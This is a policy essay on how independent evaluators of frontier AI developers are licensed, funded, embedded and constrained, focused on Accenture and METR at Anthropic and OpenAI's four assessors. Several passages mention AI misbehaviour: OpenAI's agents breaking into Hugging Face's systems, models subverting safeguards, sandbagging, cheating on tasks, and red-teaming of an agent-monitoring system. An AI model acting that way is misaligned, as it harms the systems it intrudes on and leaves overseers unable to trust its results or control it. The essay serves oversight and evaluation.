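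In mid-September, the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The next Congress will have large Democratic majorities, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects a strong standalone AI bill to be difficult to pass. He thinks it could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

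### Scarce, lenient and entrenched assessors

Licensing private assessors will not help much if there are too few of them. Hatheway noted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (May 2026) that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. A federal requirement would create steady demand for evaluators, which should attract some of these researchers.

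The number of teams need not be very large. By the same rough arithmetic as for the EU's Code, testing five developers for four kinds of risk three times a year would occupy at least five or six teams. Conflict rules as narrow as California's 12-month limit would exclude few candidates, because that limit applies only to subjects the person recently worked on.

A more serious problem is that developers can choose among competing IVOs, so an IVO can win business by being lenient. The bill tries to prevent this mainly by threatening IVOs with the loss of their licenses. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced a similar threat, yet many still sold false readings.

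AI assessors may be even harder to catch, because catastrophes are rare and a careless IVO could approve several dangerous models before one caused visible harm. To revoke a license in time, the government would need other evidence, such as results from repeating a sample of each IVO's tests on the same checkpoint. California's proposal to assign evaluators would also address the cause of the problem, because a reputation for leniency would no longer bring in work. But the proposed surcharge implies that companies would still pay the fees, and the Gujarat experiment tested assignment only together with central payment and back-checks.

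Licensing could also protect established evaluators. SB 813 requires "demonstrated expertise", which is hard to demonstrate without access to frontier models, and developers decide who gets that access. Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act doesn't write any single testing method into law, so a newcomer with a better method could compete. But new organizations may still lack the access they need to demonstrate expertise. A regulator could offer provisional licenses to groups that work under an experienced IVO, or require developers to give qualified applicants an older model on which to prove their skill.

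### Government review and the voluntary accord

Instead of licensing private assessors, the federal government could test the models itself, as it already does to some extent. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers give agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and classified tests of cyber capability determine which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). If a developer allows the full 30 days, agencies get roughly the 20 business days that evaluators want.

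The program may be less voluntary than it sounds. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer who says he is not speaking for OpenAI, argued in June that the program had become a licensing system in practice. He noted that the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable and that OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. He supports action on catastrophic risk but objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A private IVO with published criteria would at least avoid that problem.

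Government testers don't depend on developers for contracts, but they can face pressure from their own superiors. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead CAISSI, the federal testing center, to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought the same ties could bring it more prominence and money. Hatheway similarly objects that review by intelligence officials with industry's help isn't independent. Publishing the results would be a useful safeguard. The federal agency that crash-tests cars publishes its data, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports.

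CAISSI's budget is too small for it to replace private evaluators soon. It could more realistically repeat some of their tests and do the work that needs classified information. Private IVOs would then provide most of the staff, and the government would have its own evidence about which IVOs were reliable.

The voluntary accord of September 2026, in which the executives of six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is less demanding than either approach. Without uniform rules on who is independent, a company can keep this pledge by choosing a friendly evaluator and a narrow question. But the accord needs no vote in Congress, and California's criteria could strengthen it. Once the state has designated its first IVOs, the six companies could agree to use only evaluators that meet those criteria and to have them test each major release.

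## Accenture and METR as evaluators of Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of embedded evaluators so that outsiders could check whether it was keeping a promise to slow down (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that the developer follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared this to bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to admitting such a team without waiting for its competitors, and gave the nonprofit METR as an example of a suitable evaluator.

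Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. METR followed in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The two evaluators have different conflicts of interest. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Anthropic's products. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its staff have close personal ties to their employees.

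### The agreement with Accenture

Faculty, an AI company that Accenture acquired, leads the work. It will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, assess whether the models act as intended, and try to make them misbehave. Faculty has tested models for other leading developers and built an early warning system for the UK's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents the money as building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's press release says the companies will invest it "in AI safety", which could also cover research or services unrelated to checking Anthropic. The amount that will pay for evaluators is therefore unclear, but even a small part of the total would be large for this field. Spread evenly,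 $1 billion is $200 million a year, whereas METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It cited the work's importance and urgency, and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture may also work for other developers, and Anthropic may add other evaluators, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported. Working for other developers matters to Accenture because a company that puts $1 billion into a new line of business needs customers, and there are only a few frontier developers. If the others think it treated Anthropic harshly, they may choose another evaluator.

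The companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies use Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The press releases about the evaluation work did not address this potential conflict of interest. When NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond.

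### The letter of September 18

On the day of the appointment, the AI Evaluator Forum published its public letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The signatories want evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", and the letter sets three minimum conditions for this:

- Frontier AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator's organization.
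- The organization may not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.
- It may not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Some of the Forum's members compete with consultancies for evaluation work. A rule against evaluators doing other business with AI companies benefits these members, since most of them do little such business. But the SEC wrote a similar rule for financial auditors without having any such interest.

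Accenture and METR both seem to meet the condition on ownership. Accenture's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic has a stake in it or any say in how it is run. METR is an independent nonprofit. The condition would stop Anthropic from owning an evaluator, but it would not stop an evaluator or its staff from owning shares in Anthropic. The SEC's rules forbid auditors from owning shares in their clients, whereas the letter covers evaluators' shareholdings only through a general requirement to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

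Accenture fails the condition on other business, because 30,000 trained employees and a joint business group with Anthropic are hard to call insignificant. The letter does not define "significant", and Accenture could argue that no single partnership is vital to a company with about 9,000 clients and $70 billion in yearly revenue. By that measure, it depends far less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would on its main client. The SEC's rules would not allow the partnership either. An audit firm may buy a client's products as an ordinary customer, so Accenture's use of Claude Code might be acceptable, but it may not go into business with the client.

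The partnership gives Accenture two reasons to prefer good results. It wants to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and it sells its clients projects built on Claude, which would be harder to sell if its evaluators found Claude unsafe. Separating Faculty from the rest of Accenture could help, but Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

Accenture announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week before its deal with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Working with both companies may make Accenture less likely to favor either. It also gives Accenture a stake in the whole industry's success, and the letter's condition applies to business with any frontier developer.

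METR is a less clear case. It sells nothing to developers, but they give it free access to their models and large numbers of tokens. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect all three. The access and tokens are probably not "commercial business", since METR provides only its evaluations in return, but they are a benefit that a developer could withdraw. METR calls the tokens "significant" but doesn't give their value. A yearly estimate of the value of each developer's tokens would let readers compare it with METR's budget.

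There is no sign that either evaluator's pay depends on its findings, but that rules out only the most direct conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavorable report may still wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Accenture could lose a contract and perhaps a partnership, and METR could lose its access.

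### METR's money and people

METR started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Other staff previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

METR relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It received $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but METR is clearly growing fast. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. Several other supporters have links to effective altruism.

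METR gets some of its money from governments. AISI funds it, and the European AI Office pays it under a small contract for advice on the risk of losing control of AI. The AI Office is also working on its scoring system for outside evaluators, so it may one day score METR. This could give METR a reason to please regulators, which might make it harsher on developers.

METR has become stricter about donors. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from AI lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule stated on METR's website does not mention investors or former employees who still own shares.

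METR's approach to staff conflicts is more flexible than the SEC's specific bans, which make no exception for scarce skills. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies, and its new policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Under that policy, METR could keep an expert with a conflict if nobody else could do the work.

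METR stated that some people directly involved in an evaluation had "close personal relationships" with AI company staff, and that it worked from Constellation, a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. The first statement leaves out details that matter, because a close relationship could be a marriage or a friendship from college. Without naming anyone, METR could say how many team members had such a tie, whether it was to a spouse, relative or friend, and whether that person owned shares or worked on the model under test.

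David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's disclosures partly support this: they confirm close ties to the staff of AI companies but don't name the companies.

The evidence about investors is weaker. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes reporting that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and prominent donor to effective altruist causes, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company and said it could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz has said that all their shares are in the foundation and bring "no personal benefit".

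A widely read post claimed that this wealth ultimately pays for METR, but Protos said it had not checked the claim. The two philanthropic organizations in the post, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, are not on METR's public list of supporters. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose donors it does not identify. METR responds to such criticism by saying it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This doesn't fully answer Sacks, because an investor in an AI company need not be an AI company or an executive at one. A complete list of METR's large donors, including those behind the pooled funds, would mostly settle the question.

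### What a kinship rule would catch

Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to be as independent as accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic. In Gyges's example, people would generally consider an accountant to have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

That is a fair description of how such a tie would look, but the SEC's specific family rules are narrower and do not cover friends, housemates or former partners. The table applies rules like the SEC's to several hypothetical ties between an embedded evaluator and Anthropic:

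| The evaluator's tie | Result under rules like the SEC's |
|---|---|
| Her husband owns Anthropic shares | She can't work on the evaluation |
| Her brother runs Anthropic's internal safety tests | She can't work on the evaluation, if his job counts as one with influence over what she checks |
| A close friend or former housemate trains Anthropic's models | No specific ban, so the general standard decides |
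| She worked at Anthropic until last year | She can't evaluate models from her time there, and must sell any shares |
| A foundation that owns under 1% of Anthropic gives her employer grants | No specific ban, so the general standard decides |

The general standard depends on how the ties would look to an informed outsider. It might allow one friendship but exclude a team with many friends at the company, a shared workplace and donors who hold the company's shares, even if each tie would be acceptable alone.

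METR could probably follow a family rule without giving up the work. Only six of its fewer than 50 full-time staff are embedded at Anthropic. Including their supervisors and report reviewers, METR might need only about ten people with no spouse, partner or close relative in a relevant job there. An exact copy of the SEC's rule would be harder to meet, because it also covers every partner in the lead audit partner's office. METR is so small that this could mean all its senior staff. Limiting the rule to people who can influence the evaluation would keep most of the benefit.

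Accenture could easily find ten people with no relatives at Anthropic among its 799,000 employees, so it would pass a kinship rule even though its business partnership with Anthropic is probably the larger conflict of interest. The letter's minimum conditions exclude Accenture but do not mention family or friends. A good standard for embedded evaluators needs rules on both business and personal ties.

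### The objection from a shared community

Some critics argue that the evaluation nonprofits draw their staff, donors and ideas from the same circles as the AI companies, so they are likely to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Evaluators may also soften their criticism because they will have to defend it to friends, or because they hope to work at the company later. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. The same limit on authority would apply equally to Accenture.

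It is hard to say which way a shared outlook would bias the results. METR believes that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and people with that fear may be quick to see danger in a high score. A finding of danger may lead to restrictions, but it can also help the developer, because customers and investors learn from it that the model is powerful. Gujarat's polluting plants had no comparable reason to welcome a bad report. An evaluator's critics should therefore check for exaggerated abilities as well as missed ones.

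The main reply is that expertise is scarce. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide. METR has also investigated matters that embarrass its partners. With the nonprofit Redwood Research, it documented how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR was investigating similar incidents at Anthropic. This is some evidence that METR's ties don't stop it from reporting such matters, although OpenAI had invited the first investigation and could have chosen not to.

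The scarcity of expertise is a good reason to hire people who used to work at AI companies, but it does not justify every tie to those companies. METR could move out of an office center that hosts AI company staff without losing expertise. It could also require new employees to sell their shares in developers if they can, and bar those who can't from evaluating those developers.

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can do evaluations too. They could bring in people with other backgrounds, such as biologists from outside the AI industry. But developers would still decide whether to give them access.

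Large consultancies could add staff quickly. Accenture also knows how ordinary businesses use AI, which should help its evaluators notice risks that a specialist in rogue AI might miss. But this knowledge comes from the same client work that causes its conflict of interest. Faculty is not a complete outsider either, because leading AI developers were its customers before Anthropic appointed it.

Embedding may also create new personal ties. The six METR employees with office space at Anthropic will get to know the people whose work they judge. Most financial auditors visit the client for part of the year, while an embedded evaluator may see the same people every day. Embedded staff should probably rotate more often than the SEC's five-year rule requires, perhaps every year or two. The evaluation team would lose some knowledge of the company at each change, so it would be better to replace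 staff a few at a time.

### Pooled money, disclosure and several evaluators

Under the pooled system that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, the common fund would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company could contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for evaluators and rotate them after a set period. The plan also includes a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

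Anthropic can clearly afford this. Spending $1 billion over five years would average $200 million a year, four times the top contribution in the plan. Without waiting for its competitors, it could promise several years of money to an independent fund now and let others join later. A fund with only one contributor would still depend on that company when the money ran out, but much less than an evaluator whose contract the company can end. Anthropic's argument from urgency is reasonable for the first few months, while no fund exists, but less convincing for a five-year plan. A published end date for direct payment would make the long-term promise easier to believe.

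Pooled funding would not solve the main problems of either evaluator. Accenture would still sell services built on Claude, whoever paid for its tests. METR already takes no payment from Anthropic, and a fund would not change its staff's friendships or its need for access. Small groups that need a developer's fee to survive would gain the most.

Government funding would make evaluators financially independent of developers. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". But an evaluator with a single government funder would be exposed to political pressure. A future administration might agree with Sacks about METR and end its funding. The United States also spends little on this work now, as the small budget of its federal testing center shows. A mix of government money and a levy on developers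 would be more stable than either alone.

Disclosure is much easier, and evaluators can start at once. Anthropic and Accenture could easily have mentioned their joint business group in the September announcements and explained how they would keep it separate from the evaluations. Disclosure works best when it allows readers to judge how serious a conflict is. To decide how much to trust a favorable report, readers need to know the yearly revenue from Accenture's other business with Anthropic and whether evaluators' bonuses depend on it, not just that the business exists.

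The letter also asks developers to embed several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Anthropic has two evaluators so far, the consultancy Accenture and the nonprofit METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), considers them good choices but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

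OpenAI's four assessors each have a different focus, so they can cover more ground but may not catch one another's mistakes. METR also works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a weakness in its methods could affect the evidence about two of the leading developers.

Accenture and METR could check each other better because their conflicts of interest are so different. Anthropic could ask both to test the same checkpoint for one especially dangerous ability, without seeing each other's results. If both found that the model lacked the ability, neither a wish to sell Claude nor friendships at Anthropic would easily explain the agreement. They might still disagree for innocent reasons, such as different elicitation methods, so they would need to publish their methods with their results. Duplicate tests take up scarce experts' time, so it would make sense to run them only for the few results on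 which a release decision depends.

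## What evaluators may see and publish at Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator with no shares in a developer, no relatives on its staff and no other business with it can still lose its independence through its contract. The contract determines which models and records the evaluator sees, which questions it may investigate and what it may publish. For example, if the developer has to approve the final report, it can hold back an unfavorable one.

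Developers have good reasons for some restrictions, because embedded evaluators see unreleased models and training methods that competitors would like to copy. But the same information can show how dangerous a model is. The public letter on embedded evaluators, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October 2026, therefore also calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

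### The negotiations in October

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

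Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

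A new evaluator might well misunderstand a developer's systems or accidentally reveal a secret, so it is reasonable for the developer to comment on a draft. A right to approve the draft is harder to justify, because new evaluators have the most to gain from the developer's goodwill and approval gives the developer one more way to pressure them. The approval right could at least expire after an evaluator's first report.

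The companies also discussed having their own employees observe evaluators. Observers might prevent leaks, but employees would probably be less willing to admit a problem in front of a colleague. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so they evidently did not apply such a ban to whole organizations. A ban on individuals would do less harm, because METR could send different people to each company.

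Some older arrangements also gave developers a lot of control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company. The public version could include only the nonpublic information that the companies approved.

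An evaluator may also soften a report even if nobody can veto it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the evaluators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

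### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. The six METR employees work on company computers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic's employees may share other information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

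METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a public objection from METR would be embarrassing.

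METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

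If SecureBio concluded that the chapter was too optimistic, Anthropic could keep the criticism private. This is a weakness in the system, because biological weapons are one of the areas where outside evidence is most important. Letting SecureBio announce that Anthropic had refused approval to publish would be a simple improvement and would not reveal any dangerous biology.

Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators are stricter than its current arrangements. It wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, independence rules out, for example, owning the developer's shares or receiving funding from it. SecureBio is not yet free to publish, and Accenture receives money from Anthropic.

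### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has a separate task, which Mowshowitz describes using the organizations' own announcements:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could subvert OpenAI's safeguards. They will check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
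- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR had proposed a broader survey. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations also intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.
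- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

None of these tasks mainly tests dangerous capabilities such as hacking or biology, which OpenAI has outside teams test separately. OpenAI's account of external testing says that since GPT-4, the company has given these teams early checkpoints before release and let them apply their own methods. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks were the main purpose of the embedded teams Amodei had proposed.

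Apollo has the most detailed public terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team will get relevant code and data, the results of training runs and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavorable.

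OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with staff help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

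Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the shutdown. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it works well only if Apollo can get the relevant records.

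The main terms at the two companies compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's risk assessment staff, with three excluded categories | More limited | Selected models, data and records; limited contact with staff; no Slack |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Narrow in the lowest tier, such as one chapter of a risk report | A separate agreed task for each assessor |
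| Funding | METR takes no payment, but has received free access and tokens | Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing power to Apollo and Transluce |
| Redaction | Narrow, predefined categories; METR can object publicly | Anthropic can comment on a new evaluator's draft before approving it | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
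| Delay | None reported | The lowest tier must wait for approval | OpenAI may request one |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Only with approval in the lowest tier | Yes, but Transluce can't report on internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for checking the company as a whole. One important advantage of OpenAI's terms over those in Anthropic's lowest tier is that an assessor can publish an unfavorable conclusion without OpenAI's approval.

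### What Anthropic redacted from METR's November report

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview employees.

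According to the opening of the assessment, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reported. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

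Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full).

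METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR said the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

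The redactions did not stop METR from publishing an awkward conclusion while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, less than two months after Amodei had called for slower progress. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, so METR's personal ties to AI company staff matter more than they would in a fully documented report.

McCandlish's argument is plausible because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial position would give the same reason, and the public can't tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government institute such as AISI read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were necessary.

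It is unclear whether the October terms would have led to fewer redactions. McCandlish said the assessment began well before the embedded program and was separate from it, and Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, a broader right than it has under the new terms. But Anthropic considers information about training and computing power commercially sensitive. If the predefined categories include these subjects, Anthropic could redact much of the same evidence.

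### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

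Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much with outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in an open letter. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them.

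The public evidence does not show which account is right. In its statement, OpenAI did not identify the sensitive information or who received it, so the alleged violations may or may not have involved METR. Companies normally withhold details about individual employees, and doing so may protect the employees as well as the company.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Anthropic lets staff treat METR as colleagues, apart from a few listed categories, and this rule is easier to follow than a system of approved contacts. OpenAI could give every employee a written list of what they may and may not discuss, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it in good faith.

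### Why access matters, and what it puts at risk

An evaluator with too little access can produce a false negative, a result that misses an ability the model has. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about dangerous biology, and the developer has set a capability threshold of 60. The evaluator receives only the public version, whose safeguards block 50 of the correct answers. The evaluator therefore sees 30 correct answers and might report that the model is well below the threshold.

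A careful evaluator would notice the model's refusals, but to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, the evaluator would need a version with fewer safeguards or permission to train the model further so that it stops refusing. An evaluator with access to the model's written reasoning could also look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose.

Limited access can also make a model look more capable than it is. An evaluator who sees only that a model completed a task may count a success that the model achieved by cheating. But missing an ability is usually more dangerous, because the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs.

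Giving more people access to a developer's secrets creates more ways for those secrets to leak, and attackers may find a small nonprofit easier to break into than a large company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

OpenAI also reported incidents in two sets of outside cyber evaluations. AISI had deliberately given models internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. At Irregular, a security testing company, a configuration mistake let models reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated.

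Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting which of their staff see confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers can also keep sensitive material on their own computers, as Anthropic may be able to do with the equipment it gave METR.

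These precautions make some restrictions harder to defend. Security is a strong reason not to send a copy of an unreleased model to an evaluator's office, but letting an evaluator read relevant Slack messages on a company laptop is much less risky, especially if the evaluator can already see source code and training data, as OpenAI's assessors can.

### Six people and a frontier developer

A small team can't read everything, even with excellent access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also trying to design its own tests. He still welcomes the arrangement, but as a pilot that Anthropic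 should expand as its models become more capable.

A narrow task is more manageable. Apollo's six people have four months for four claims, or about six person-months for each. In another project this year, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Small teams can find serious problems where they look, but their reassuring results deserve less weight unless the report explains how much they had time to check.

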